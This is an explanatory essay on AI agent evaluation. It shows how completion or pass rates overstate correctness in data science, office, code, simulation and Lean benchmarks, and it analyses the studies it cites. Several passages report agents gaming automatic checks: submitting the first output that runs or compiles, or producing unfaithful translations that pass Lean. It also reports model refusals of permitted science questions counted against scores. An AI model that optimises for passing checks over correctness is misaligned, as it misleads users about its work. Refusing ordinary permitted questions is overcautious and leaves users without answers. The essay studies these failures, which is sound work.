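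In software, people often confuse the share of tests passed with the share of tasks solved. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent on five repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Its repairs passed 80% of the hidden tests on average, but only one of the five passed all of them and so solved its task. Five tasks are far too few to estimate the gap's usual size, but the gap is easy to understand, because most tests of a large program don't concern the fault that needs repair.

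Jiang and colleagues also criticise a misuse of pass@k, a common measure of the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If c of n independent attempts succeeded, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − (n − c choose k)/(n choose k)

Some benchmark software calculates pass@k using the number of tests as n and the number of passed tests as c, instead of the number of programs generated and the number that are correct. A single program that passes 4 of its 10 tests then scores 1 − 6/252, or 97.6%, for k = 5, although the program has failed. Even when evaluators calculate it properly, pass@5 describes a user who can make five attempts and recognise a correct one, which a user who receives a single unemployment figure cannot do.

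Measures of abstention need the same care. *AgentAbstain* (2026) pairs tasks an agent should carry out with similar ones it should decline, and scores whether the agent made the right choice. According to the paper, these scores do not measure whether the work was correct, so an agent could score well by starting the right tasks and then doing them badly.

### The counts to publish

Evaluators should publish how many tasks ended in a right answer, a wrong answer, an abstention and a non-delivery. For the invented system, the counts are 36, 20, 0 and 44 without the interpreter, and 54, 46, 0 and 0 with it. A reader can use these counts to calculate the completion rate, both kinds of accuracy and the net value for any λ. Someone who thinks a mistake does three times as much harm as a right answer does good can set λ to 3 instead of using the evaluator's choice of 1.

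Evaluations should state how they count refusals. Claude Fable 5 declines some science questions because of Anthropic's safety policies. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports two scores for it on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It scored 93.18% when the evaluator, Vals AI, passed refused questions to Claude Opus 4.8, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The higher score reflects the combined performance of two models, and the lower one reflects policy more than knowledge of science. Policy refusals should be counted as non-deliveries, preferably listed separately, because declining to answer is different from concluding that the answer cannot be determined.

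Some tasks cannot be answered from the data. *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark for data-science agents, includes such tasks, and the correct response to them is "unknown" or a null value. The same response is a failure on an answerable task, so the evaluator should report the two groups of tasks separately.

*CausalDS* also checks whether the answer file exists and can be read. A missing answer to a yes-or-no task counts as a failure. For numerical estimates, however, the benchmark measures errors only on valid answers, so it also reports the share of answers that are valid. Otherwise, an agent could appear more accurate by crashing on the difficult estimates.

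Totals do not show which tasks changed, so the evaluator should also release the outcome of every task under both conditions. Repeated runs help in interpreting these outcomes, because a language model can get the same task right in one run and wrong in the next by chance.

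## What happens in data science when the model can run its code?

A data-science program usually outputs a number, a table, a chart or a file of predictions, so evaluators can check separately whether the output exists and whether it is correct. When running its code lets a model produce more outputs, benchmarks that report both checks show how many of the additional ones are correct.

*ScienceAgentBench* (Chen, Chen et al., 2024) is the clearest early experiment of this kind. It contains 102 tasks drawn from 44 peer-reviewed papers in bioinformatics, computational chemistry, geography and psychology. One task is to build a model that predicts whether a drug is toxic, and another is to determine when someone wearing a motion sensor fell asleep and woke up. The language model receives the instruction and a preview of the data, and must submit a complete Python program. A trained person needed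 at least 2.5 to 3 hours on average to adapt existing code to one of these tasks.

The benchmark's valid execution rate is the share of programs that run without an error and save their output under the right file name, so it is close to a completion rate. Its success rate is the share whose output also meets a standard set for the task. For example, sleep times must match the reference values, and a chart must score at least 60 when GPT-4o judges it.

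Chen and colleagues compared three set-ups. In the first, the model wrote the program in a single pass. In the second, it could revise the program repeatedly through a simple form of self-debugging. The third was OpenHands, a general-purpose agent with a Python interpreter, a command line and a web browser.

The table compares the first two set-ups for four of the models when they had no expert advice on the task. Conditional accuracy is the success rate divided by the valid execution rate.

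| Model | Set-up | Ran | Right | Conditional accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Single pass | 51.0% | 17.7% | 35% |
| | Self-debugging | 92.2% | 32.4% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | Single pass | 52.9% | 11.8% | 22% |
| | Self-debugging | 83.3% | 22.6% | 27% |
| o1-preview | Single pass | 70.6% | 34.3% | 49% |
| | Self-debugging | 92.2% | 42.2% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Single pass | 29.4% | 5.9% | 20% |
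| | Self-debugging | 80.4% | 13.7% | 17% |

Self-debugging nearly doubled Claude's success rate by getting more programs to run. A program that ran was no more likely to be right than before. Across 102 tasks, 42 more programs ran, a net increase of 15 right programs and 27 wrong ones. The retry model predicts the same pattern for an agent that submits the first program that runs.

### The average run looks worse

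These figures are too favourable because Chen and colleagues ran every task three times and kept the best run. They preferred a right answer to a wrong one and a program that ran to one that crashed, but a user who doesn't know the answer can't choose that way.

Averaged over the three runs, 84.0% of Claude's programs ran with self-debugging, up from 36.0% without it, and 22.9% were right, up from 11.8%. Conditional accuracy, the share of running programs that were right, therefore fell from 33% to 27%. It also fell for o1-preview, from 43% to 32%, and for Llama 70B, from 16% to 11%. Of these four models, only GPT-4o improved, from 18% to 21%.

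Keeping the best of three runs hides the fall because nearly all of the debugged programs already ran. Choosing among three could hardly increase the number that ran, but it could still replace a wrong result with a right one. In the single pass, keeping the best run increased the number of programs that ran and the number with right results by about the same factor.

On average, the additional results look much less valuable. With self-debugging, o1-preview finished 28.4 more tasks per hundred but got only 3.2 more right, or about one more correct answer for every nine additional tasks finished. For Claude, the ratio was a little under one in four.

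Some of the fall may be a composition effect, but the repairs may also have made some programs worse. Chen and colleagues examined 50 failed runs of Claude with self-debugging and found that in 30 the program ran but did the wrong thing. When the agent could not get a graph neural network to work, for example, it sometimes switched to a simpler network that ran but predicted too poorly to pass. The published totals don't show how much each explanation contributed.

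Human raters also scored Claude's self-debugged programs stage by stage, without knowing which had succeeded. The programs came from a version of the experiment in which experts supplied formulas, explanations and advice on tools. Successful and failed programs differed most clearly in how they loaded and processed the data, and did not differ in how they formatted and saved the output. The agent could produce a proper file, and its mistakes were mostly in earlier stages.

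In a single pass, the expert advice itself lowered the share of Claude's programs that ran from 51.0% to 41.2% but raised the share that were right from 17.7% to 21.6%. Judging the advice only by how many programs ran would therefore have made it look harmful. Some of the advice recommended specialised tools, which the model often misused. Without the advice, the model tended to stay with familiar tools and sometimes wrote a program that ran but produced an empty figure.

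### More tools did not help

OpenHands gave the models more ways to act than self-debugging did, but without expert advice, all five models tested with both did worse with OpenHands. Claude's programs ran on 87.3% of the tasks with OpenHands but were correct on only 21.6%. Compared with a single pass, 37 more programs ran and 4 more were correct. Mistral Large 2 solved fewer tasks with OpenHands (9.8%) than in a single pass (13.7%), although more of its programs ran.

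Much of the trouble came from OpenHands' special commands for editing files. Claude struggled with them in 23 of 50 failed runs, sometimes making the same faulty edit repeatedly. This also made OpenHands expensive, at $0.96 per task compared with $0.06 for self-debugging. GPT-4o handled the tools better, and with expert advice it did better in OpenHands than with self-debugging. So systems that can run code can get very different results, even with the same underlying model. These agents are from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of how well current models edit files.

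### When delivery decided the score

In the Kaggle modelling tasks of *DSBench*, also from 2024, Code Interpreter with GPT-3.5 delivered twice as many files as AutoGen but got nearly the same quality score. This was unusual, since for the stronger models the quality score increased with the number of files delivered.

| Model | Agent | File produced | Quality score | Quality per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
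| GPT-4 | AutoGen | 87.8% | 45.5 | 52 |
| | Code Interpreter | 54.1% | 26.1 | 48 |
| GPT-4o | AutoGen | 71.6% | 34.7 | 49 |
| | Code Interpreter | 44.6% | 19.9 | 45 |
| GPT-4o mini | AutoGen | 23.0% | 11.2 | 49 |
| | Code Interpreter | 39.2% | 16.9 | 43 |

Quality per file, again assuming that a missing file scores zero, ranges only from 43 to 52, while the share of files produced varies almost fourfold. In these six cases, an agent's score therefore depended mostly on how often it produced a file. An engineer trying to raise that score in 2024 would have done well to work on the crashes first.

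Even so, an agent that delivered every file, at a quality score of about 50 per file, would have scored well below human contestants. Their code scored 65 in the 22 competitions for which *DSBench* ran it.

### A case where the interpreter seemed to hurt

*DSBench* also has 466 questions from ModelOff, a financial-modelling contest in which people answer questions about Excel workbooks. GPT-4o answered 28.1% correctly on its own, 34.1% in AutoGen and 23.8% with Code Interpreter. The lower score with Code Interpreter is odd, since the tool lets the model compute with the spreadsheet, and *DSBench* does not explain it.

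One difference is how the data reached the model. On its own, GPT-4o received the workbook's contents as text in its prompt, while in AutoGen it received the file's location and had to open the file with code. Code Interpreter probably worked similarly, since the researchers uploaded the files to OpenAI's platform in the modelling tasks. An agent that opens a workbook with code can miss a second table on the same sheet or mistake a heading for data. Such mistakes are easy to make with these workbooks because some have their labels in the first row and others in the first column.

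GPT-4o also had to open the file in AutoGen and still improved, so that step can't fully explain the drop with Code Interpreter. AutoGen puts several agents into a conversation where they can revise earlier code, and Code Interpreter may have stopped sooner. The drop was also larger for weaker models, perhaps because they lacked some skill needed to use the tool. GPT-3.5 fell from 20.4% to 11.2% with Code Interpreter, while GPT-4 stayed at about 26%.

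There is also good reason to doubt that the drop is general. GPT-4o's drop amounts to 20 questions, and the benchmark draws its questions from 38 competitions, with 3 to 50 questions each. Questions in a competition usually share the same background and data, so an agent that misreads one large workbook could lose 20 answers at once. When every competition counts equally, GPT-4o does better with Code Interpreter (22.7%) than without it (19.3%). On ten randomly chosen competitions, which the researchers used for a comparison with people, GPT-4o scored 23.1% alone and 33.7% with Code Interpreter, slightly outscoring AutoGen.

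The drop therefore seems to come from a few competitions with many questions, so it is weak evidence that an interpreter makes a model worse at analysing data. We also cannot tell whether Code Interpreter failed those questions by answering wrongly or by not answering, because the grader marked unfinished calculations as wrong and *DSBench* reports only accuracy for this part.

### Where agents lose points now

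To see whether non-delivery is still a main cause of failure, one can split the lost score in two. If an agent completes a share D of the tasks and has an overall score of S, both in per cent, then

100 − S = (100 − D) + (D − S)

The first term on the right is the loss from tasks with no usable result, and the second is the loss from results that were delivered but fell short. Dividing 100 − D by 100 − S gives the share of the loss that comes from non-delivery. This calculation assumes that every missing result would have been right, so it may overstate how much completion explains.

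Averaged across runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 88.2 points on ScienceAgentBench in a single pass, and failure to deliver a result accounted for 64.0 of them, or 73%. With self-debugging, it lost 77.1 points, and failure to deliver accounted for 16.0, or 21%. So even in 2024, a simple loop was enough to make wrong results the larger source of lost points.

Zhang and Sun (2026), in *SciNav*, tested somewhat newer models on the same benchmark. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with self-debugging had an average valid execution rate of 84.3% and a success rate of 22.5%, almost the same as Claude 3.5 in the original experiment. Their agent, SciNav, starts with five different solutions, has a language model compare candidates in pairs, and improves the better ones. With Claude 3.7, its code ran less often (72.5%) but was correct more often (25.5%). The share of tasks where the code ran but gave a wrong result fell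 from about 62% to 47%.

SciNav finished fewer tasks than the self-debugging agent but did better on both measures that matter to a user. Part of the difference in completion comes from the set-up, because SciNav had at most three debugging steps and the self-debugging agent had ten. SciNav also cost 13 times as much per task. But its method of choosing between candidates clearly helped. In a test with GPT-4o, the success rate was 15.2% when SciNav picked candidates at random and 18.6% when it compared them in pairs.

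Zhang and Sun also classified about 20 of SciNav's failures. In 68% of them, the agent wrote programs that ran, but none was correct. In 16%, none of its programs ran, and in another 16%, it wrote a correct program but submitted a different one. The models in these tests date from 2024 and early 2025, so the success rates no longer reflect what AI can do.

More recently, Yan and colleagues compared seven agents on the 500 tasks of DA-Code, a benchmark of data cleaning, analysis and machine learning. All seven used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the differences in their scores come from the software around the model. The scores allow partial credit.

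| Agent | Completed | Score | Share of lost score due to non-delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-Guru | 70.8% | 20.1 | 37% |
| Data Interpreter | 84.8% | 28.6 | 21% |
| AutoGen | 86.6% | 35.8 | 21% |
| DA-Agent | 90.0% | 43.6 | 18% |
| smolagents | 91.6% | 38.5 | 14% |
| DS-STAR | 96.8% | 46.4 | 6% |
| RADAR | 98.4% | 52.9 | 3% |

Agents that complete more data science tasks generally score higher, but there is little left to gain from completing more. If DS-STAR had delivered the 3.2% of results it was missing, at the same quality as the rest, its score would have risen by about 1.5 points. Flaws in the results it did deliver lost it about 50 points. Yan and colleagues' audit of zero-scored runs similarly found far more silent errors than missing results.

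In the same team's results on two other benchmarks, correctness still varied widely. DABStep has 450 questions about financial data, most of them hard. DS-STAR answered 86.1% of the easy questions and 22.8% of the hard ones correctly, while RADAR, an agent that checks its operations against the data, answered 80.6% and 47.1%. KramaBench has 104 tasks that require an agent to find the right files in a large collection before analysing them. Agents using the newer GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.22 and 0.74 on it, and human experts scored 0.77. When Yan and colleagues gave DS-STAR the right files, its score with DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 0.48 to 0.58, so finding the files was only part of the difficulty.

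**MLE-bench.** The leading agents almost always deliver predictions on MLE-bench, a set of 75 Kaggle competitions. An agent earns a medal in a competition if its predictions would have placed high enough among the human entries. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) lists the published results beside its own.

| Agent | Model | Valid submission | Medal |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | 53.3% | 35.1% |
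| ML-Master | DeepSeek-R1 | 93.3% | 29.3% |
| ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 95.6% | 56.4% |
| AIBuildAI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 63.1% |
| MLEvolve | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 65.3% |
| Pro² Agent, 24 hours | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | 100% | 70.7% |
| Pro² Agent, 48 hours | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | 100% | 76.0% |

The agents had different hardware and time limits, so the comparison is not controlled. R&D-Agent made no valid submission in almost half of the competitions, yet it won more medals than ML-Master, which made valid submissions in nearly all of them. About two thirds of R&D-Agent's valid submissions earned a medal, compared with less than a third of ML-Master's. In 72% of the competitions where R&D-Agent missed a medal, it had made no valid submission. Pro² Agent made a valid submission in every competition, so the four extra medals it won with 48 hours instead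 of 24 came from better submissions.

In harder competitions, agents now usually still make valid submissions, but the quality is lower. According to *MARS* (2026), ML-Master 2.0 made valid submissions in all of the easier competitions and in 93.9% of the medium-difficulty ones, while its medal rate fell from 75.8% in the easier competitions to 50.9% in the medium-difficulty ones.

Missing a medal is a much milder failure than giving the wrong unemployment figure. Pro² Agent beat the median human entry in 84% of the competitions, so some of its submissions without a medal were respectable. In one competition, 150 teams share a perfect score, and *MLE-World* (2026) reports that a submission scoring 0.99996 won nothing. Counting medals can also reverse a ranking. In the same study, Fusion made valid submissions more often than the older agent AIDE (96.1% and 78.4%), and its average share of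 human entries beaten was about ten points higher, but it won gold half as often (5.9% and 11.8%). Fusion is the better choice for a user who needs a decent model every time, but might not be for one who wants an occasional winner.

Two scientific benchmarks show a similar gap between finishing a task and doing it well. *NatureBench* (2026) asks agents to match the best published results from papers in the Nature family of journals. Claude Opus 4.7 produced a valid result on every task but matched the published one on only 47.8%. On *K-Bench* (2026), a collection of real requests from scientists, time or length limits cut off at most 3.9% of the runs of three leading models. Across all the models tested, only 47.8% of the runs that were not cut off counted as successful.

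### Where non-delivery survives

Published scores can leave out failed runs. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) had four agents try to improve on published machine-learning models. Gemini 3.1 Pro often failed to save its final model, so the researchers reran the whole process until they had a model to score. This is a fair way to measure the quality of its models, but a user who ran it only once would often have ended up without a saved model.

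Long tasks with several outputs are a more serious exception. *FrontierChallenge* (2026) tested agents on 97 scientific workflows, each requiring a set of mutually consistent files. Average scores ranged from 67.5 to 87.9, but the agents fully passed only 3.1% to 20.6% of the workflows. They typically did most of the work but left some required part missing or wrong. Whether this counts as non-delivery depends on what the user can do with an incomplete set. A scientist may be able to repair one faulty table, but a program that expects every file in the right form will stop. Agents rarely hand in nothing on tasks like these, but they still can't reliably complete them.

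Agents now also deliver results when they should not. *TrustDABench* (2026) includes data-analysis questions that cannot be answered from the data. GPT-5.5 was the best of the tested models at refusing these questions, but it still failed to refuse properly on about two thirds of them. Claude Sonnet 5 failed on about four fifths. On a benchmark with only answerable questions, the same habit would show up as a high completion rate.

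## Does the same pattern appear outside data science?

Outside data science, researchers have studied models that produce formatted documents, C programs, airflow simulations and theorems written for a computer to check. Each field has an automatic test, such as whether a program compiles or a simulation runs to the end. In all four fields, researchers have compared how often a model's work passes that test with how often, or how closely, it matches what the user asked for.

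### Office documents

China's National Computer Rank Examination includes practical tasks in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. In *Mind the Gap*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called OfficeEval from 200 of them. In one Word task, the candidate corrects a recurring typo, sets the paper size, adds a watermark, splits a paragraph into two columns and sorts a table. Grading software then checks the file against a list of criteria (7,118 across the whole benchmark), such as whether the title has the right font or the table rows are 0.6 cm high. Each task is worth 100 points, with partial credit, so a score of 60% means the average file earned 60 points, not that 60% of the files were right. Solutions that exam candidates had shared online averaged 95.5%.

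For the single pass, the model received the instructions, pictures of the document and the file's location, and wrote one Python program. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. They could write, run and revise code for up to an hour per task. Claude Code took 23 rounds on average and Codex took 50.

| Model | Set-up | Ran | Score | Score per running program |
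|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Single pass | 61.5% | 36.6% | 60% |
| | Agent | 98.0% | 53.0% | 54% |
| GPT-5.5 | Single pass | 56.8% | 36.2% | 64% |
| | Agent | 99.0% | 68.8% | 69% |

The last column shows the score divided by the share of programs that ran, which is the closest equivalent here to conditional accuracy. It fell by about five points for Claude and rose by about six for GPT-5.5.

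Crashed programs can still earn points, although the division assumes they earn none. In the single pass, 38.5% of Claude's programs crashed but only 23.7% of its tasks scored zero, so on at least about 15% of the tasks, a program crashed and still earned points. The weakest model in the test, Grok-4.1-fast, scored 2.8% although only 2.2% of its programs ran, which would be impossible if crashed programs earned nothing. Some programs may have saved part of their work before crashing, or the original document may already have met some criteria. Either way, the single-pass figures of 60% and 64% are too high. If crashed programs earned 9 points on average, Claude's fall would disappear and GPT-5.5's rise would be larger.

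Besides getting execution feedback, the agents could control the real Office programs through Microsoft's own automation interface, while the single-pass programs had three Python libraries, one of which lacks many of PowerPoint's animation settings. GPT-5.5's largest gain was in PowerPoint, from 23.2% to 67.0%. The agents also had a disadvantage, because they had to work from the raw exam paper, without the prepared instructions and pictures. Lv and colleagues therefore present the result as a comparison of two systems, not a measurement of what feedback adds.

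Claude's Word score barely rose, from 41.6% to 42.3%. Crashes had caused fewer zero scores in Word than in the other two applications, so there were fewer points to recover. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.5's Word score rose from 30.2% to 57.4%.

Lv and colleagues also sorted the failed criteria by cause and weighted them by importance. In Claude's single pass, crashes made up 51.8% of the weighted losses and wrong details made up 29.8%. A wrong detail means the program worked on the right object but gave it, for example, the wrong colour value, chart layout or animation setting. One of Claude's Excel files lost 13 points for its chart settings even though every formula was correct. For the GPT-5.5 agent, crashes made up only 7.9% of the weighted losses and wrong details made up 89.7%.

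Wrong details caused a larger total loss for the agent than for the single pass, even though the agent's documents were much better. A slide that was never made can't have the wrong transition, so fixing a crash exposes smaller mistakes. The exact shares are uncertain because the comparison uses two different models and most of the labels come from automatic rules, which may count some missing operations as wrong details.

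The GPT-5.5 agent also scored lower than the single pass on 23 of the 200 tasks. In some of these, it damaged a working document through repeated edits. Other lower scores may be due to chance.

### Programs that compile

A compiler translates a program into a form the computer can run. It reports syntax errors and undefined names but does not run the program, so compiling successfully is weaker evidence of correctness than running without a crash. Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026), in *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, tested 16 openly available models on 699 C programming tasks. In the single-pass test, each model had one attempt per task. As an agent, it received the compiler's error messages and had up to five attempts, stopping at the first program that compiled.

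The share of programs that compiled rose for every model, by between 5.3 and 79.4 percentage points. Qwen 3 with 4 billion parameters gained the most, going from 18.0% to 97.4%. Llama 3.3, the largest model tested, went from 92.0% to 99.9%, failing on one task. The agents mostly fixed errors whose messages pointed to a specific repair, such as a missing bracket or a call to a function that did not exist. They were less successful when the model had written Python instead of C.

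To estimate correctness, Kjellberg and colleagues measured how closely each program resembled a reference solution. Two of their measures, BLEU and ROUGE, count shared words and phrases, and a third, CodeBERTScore, uses a language model to compare meaning. Most of these scores barely moved. Llama 3.3's BLEU score, for example, went from 0.229 to 0.233 on a scale from 0 to 1. They conclude that the compiler helped the models produce working programs without changing what the programs meant.

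Although the similarity scores stayed flat, the number of correct programs could have risen a lot or hardly at all. Two correct programs for the same task can look very different, while a program that stops its loop one step early looks almost the same as one that works. Adding a missing semicolon may turn a useless file into a correct program and barely change its similarity score.

The study's figures show that similarity to a reference solution is only loosely related to whether code works. CodeBERTScore's recall measures how much of the reference solution has a counterpart in the model's output. In the single pass, the small Qwen 3 model tied for the highest recall of all 16 models, at 0.78, although fewer than one in five of its programs compiled. When nearly all its programs compiled, its recall fell to 0.745. Kjellberg and colleagues call similarity an imperfect proxy for correctness.

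They also checked the programs for three tasks by hand, a total of 48 for each set-up. One task was to imitate the Unix command that lists the files in a folder.

| Set-up | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 12 | 10 | 26 |
| With compiler | 16 | 18 | 14 |

Programs that crashed or did not compile count as incorrect. With the compiler there were 12 fewer of these, but only 4 more correct programs. Among the programs that ran and attempted the task, the correct share went from 12 of 22 (55%) to 16 of 34 (47%). Three tasks are too few to establish that the share fell, but this check is better evidence about correctness than the similarity scores for all 699.

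### Simulations that run

Engineers use computational fluid dynamics to calculate how air or liquid moves, such as around a building or through a pipe. OpenFOAM, a widely used free program for this, needs input files that describe the shape of the space, the properties of the fluid, what happens at the boundaries and how to solve the equations. A simulation typically has six or seven such files, with 300 to 600 lines in total. It usually stops if the files are inconsistent, but it can run to the end if they consistently describe the wrong problem.

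In *CFDLLMBench*, Somasekharan, Yue and colleagues (2025) had models write the files for 110 simulation cases based on OpenFOAM's tutorials. A simulation counted as correct if it ran and its squared error was at most 10% of the reference solution's squared size. The best results came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Foam-Agent, a system that can look up the files of similar simulations and retry after a failed run.

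| Set-up | Ran | Right | Conditional accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 6.4% | 4.5% | 70% |
| Foam-Agent with examples, no retries | 37.3% | 20.0% | 54% |
| Foam-Agent with examples and retries | 83.6% | 33.6% | 40% |

The 70% is based on only about seven simulations that ran. The comparison between the last two rows is more reliable and better isolates the effect of retries, because both set-ups had the examples. With retries, 51 more simulations ran and 15 more were right. On 16 harder, expert-designed cases, 7 more ran and 2 more were right. In one of these, the request gave the positions and sizes of two square obstacles in a flow, but the agent built the wrong geometry.

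The same system looks much better when judged only by how often its simulations ran. *Foam-Agent* (2025), the paper that describes it, reports an "execution success rate" of 88.2% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That is close to the 83.6% in the table, but only about a third of the simulations were right.

The size of the gap also depends on the definition of "right". *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a system called ChatCFD that ran 82.1% of its cases and reached 68.1% on "physical fidelity". That measure covers the conditions, the physical models and the main features of the flow, and a simulation could pass it with a larger numerical error than Somasekharan and colleagues allow.

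Models newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same difficulty. Qu and colleagues gave an agent running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 30 tasks on simulating wind in cities. They awarded up to 60 points for complete files and records, and up to 40 for numbers that their software could reproduce from the simulation's raw output. The agent scored at least 60 in total on 28 tasks but earned points for its numbers on only 6. When the researchers added checks during the work, it earned points for its numbers on 17.

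Numbers that earned no points weren't necessarily wrong. In one task, the agent completed all three simulations but omitted the first one's raw wind speeds from its list of evidence. The main figure may have been correct, but nobody could verify it from the submission.

In *Reliability by Architecture*, Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026) found an even wider gap between valid form and correct content. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write input files for two problems about storing carbon dioxide underground. With documentation and examples, the number of structurally valid files rose from 5 of 20 to 20 of 20, but none of the resulting simulations passed the checks on physics and on agreement with the request. All 20 passed once conventional code tidied the files and took over calculating the starting conditions and well pressures from the model.

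While developing that system, they also found a clear silent error. The request was to inject 2 kg of carbon dioxide per second for 1,460 days, then stop and monitor the site until day 3,650. The generated files specified 5 or 10 kg per second and never stopped the injection. The simulations ran and even passed a test of mass conservation, because the amount stored underground matched the amount injected. The test did not check the amount injected against the request.

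### Theorems that type-check

Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and proofs for a computer to check. Lean first checks that the statement is well formed, for example that every symbol has a definition and every operation applies to the right kind of object. If someone other than the model has already written the statement, a proof that Lean accepts is very strong evidence that the statement is true. But when the model translates the statement from ordinary language, Lean can confirm only that the translation is well formed, and the translation may still differ from what the user intended.

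Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured the difference on 227 statements from university textbooks. They counted a translation as faithful if Lean accepted it and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for matching the original. This rule agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 54 of 59 translations in a separate sample.

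In a single pass, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that Lean accepted, and 45 of them (83%) were faithful. With Lean's error messages, it produced 203 that Lean accepted, and 127 of them (63%) were faithful. Faithful translations nearly tripled, while accepted translations that failed the faithfulness test rose from 9 to 76.

One of the original statements says that a nonempty set of matrices, closed under multiplication and inverses, contains the identity matrix. Lean's mathematical library assigns the zero matrix as the "inverse" of any matrix that lacks one, and the translation did not require the matrices to be invertible. A set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets all the translation's conditions. That set does not contain the identity, so the translated theorem is false. In another translation, a condition about every loop in a region became one that a trivial loop always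 satisfies, so it no longer restricted anything.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the two set-ups statement by statement, which helps explain the fall from 83% to 63%. With error messages, 90 statements gained a faithful translation and 8 lost one. Without those 8 losses, conditional accuracy would still have been only 67%, so most of the fall comes from the new translations. At least 149 statements newly passed Lean's check, and at most 90 of them (about 60%) were faithful. These statements may have been harder to begin with, or the repairs may have changed their meaning. The agent had little opportunity to notice either problem because it stopped as soon as Lean accepted a translation, like the retrying agent that submits the first program that runs.

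Letting the agent look up definitions and search the web reduced the number of unfaithful translations. With error messages and search together, the completion rate fell, as Lean accepted 189 translations instead of 203. But 132 were faithful instead of 127, so conditional accuracy rose from 63% to 70%.

The two judges were somewhat too strict, which makes the problem look larger than it is. In a version of the agent that also had a specialised translation tool, they rejected 67 of the 198 translations that Lean accepted. Human reviewers agreed that 54 of these were wrong but considered the other 13 faithful, which raises that agent's conditional accuracy from 66% to 73%. A similar correction for the single pass, based on a review by newer language models, gives 87%, so the agent's conditional accuracy is still clearly lower.

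For the newest models in the study, the difference may hardly matter. In a single pass without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced translations that Lean accepted for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements, respectively. GPT-5.2, the only judge here, rejected 54 of these translations, but a closer review found real errors in only 4. Claude Opus 5.5 carried out the first stage of that review, which did not cover the translations GPT-5.2 had accepted. The two newer models may also have seen the textbooks in training. Still, they passed Lean's check more often in one attempt than GPT-5.2 did with feedback, apparently with far fewer mistakes.

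### Where conditional accuracy rises and falls

The next table compares the experiments that give both rates. The last column shows the accuracy of newly completed tasks, calculated with the earlier formula. For office documents, accuracy means the average score.

| Field and model | Completion rate | Conditional accuracy | Accuracy of additional results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office documents, GPT-5.5 | 57% → 99% | 64% → 69% | 77% |
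| Lean statements, GPT-5.2 | 24% → 89% | 83% → 63% | 55% |
| Office documents, Claude Opus 4.7 | 62% → 98% | 60% → 54% | 45% |
| Flow simulations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37% → 84% | 54% → 40% | 29% |

Accuracy levels can't be compared between fields, because an almost correct document earns most of its points while an almost correct theorem counts as wrong. The direction of change within each row is more informative. Overall accuracy rose in every case, as it did with self-debugging on ScienceAgentBench. Conditional accuracy fell clearly for simulations and Lean statements, where the agent revised its work mainly to get past the simulator or Lean's check. Claude's smaller fall on office documents may have occurred only because crashed programs earned points.

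GPT-5.5 is the exception, and its agent had better tools as well as feedback. But Claude's agent had access to the same Office interface, so tools alone don't explain the rise. GPT-5.5's agent also took about twice as many rounds as Claude's and had a different model and surrounding software, so the experiment can't separate these causes.

Feedback added 82 faithful translations and 67 unfaithful ones for the Lean statements, a modest net gain if a wrong result does as much harm as a right one does good. For the flow simulations, the retries added 15 right results and 36 wrong ones, so on the same assumption, an engineer who trusted every completed simulation would have been better off without the retries.

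## Is it the error messages or the extra attempts that help?

An agent that reads an error message also gets another attempt. Most experiments so far have compared such an agent with a single pass, which has no error message and no extra attempt, so the results can't show which of the two helped. As in the retry model, a second attempt may work even if the agent learned nothing from the first. Researchers can measure what the message adds by comparing the agent with one that gets the same number of attempts but isn't told what went wrong.

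Feedback on failed attempts can look helpful when compared with a single attempt but harmful when compared with retries without feedback. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) tested a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters on 378 short Python problems. The model solved 56.6% of them on its first attempt, and 68.8% with up to eight retries that each showed it the failed program and the test output. When Verma instead repeated the original question up to eight times, the model solved 74.9%.

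*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared self-repair, in which a model explains and corrects its own failed program, with independent attempts on the same budget. Varied first attempts helped more than many repairs of the same program. On a set of interview and competition problems, GPT-4 did about 5% better when it wrote 10 programs and repaired each failure once than when it wrote 20 independent programs. When it wrote 2 programs and repaired each up to 10 times, it did 3% worse than with 22 independent programs.

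GPT-4's explanations of its errors were a weak point. Olausson and colleagues asked human programmers to explain what was wrong with 40 of GPT-4's failed programs. GPT-4's repairs passed the tests 52.6% of the time with the programmers' explanations and 33.3% of the time with its own. Its explanations were plainly inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the programmers'. Good feedback can therefore help a retry, but an error message and the model's own reading of it may not be good enough.

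### The Eurostat experiment

Necula ran the same kind of comparison on official statistics in September 2026, using thirty questions drawn from seven Eurostat datasets on subjects such as population, unemployment, prices and energy. Each question named its dataset, so the model didn't have to find it. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a Python program that queried Eurostat's live service, and Necula compared the result with an answer calculated from a saved copy of the data. The model attempted every question three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 360 runs.

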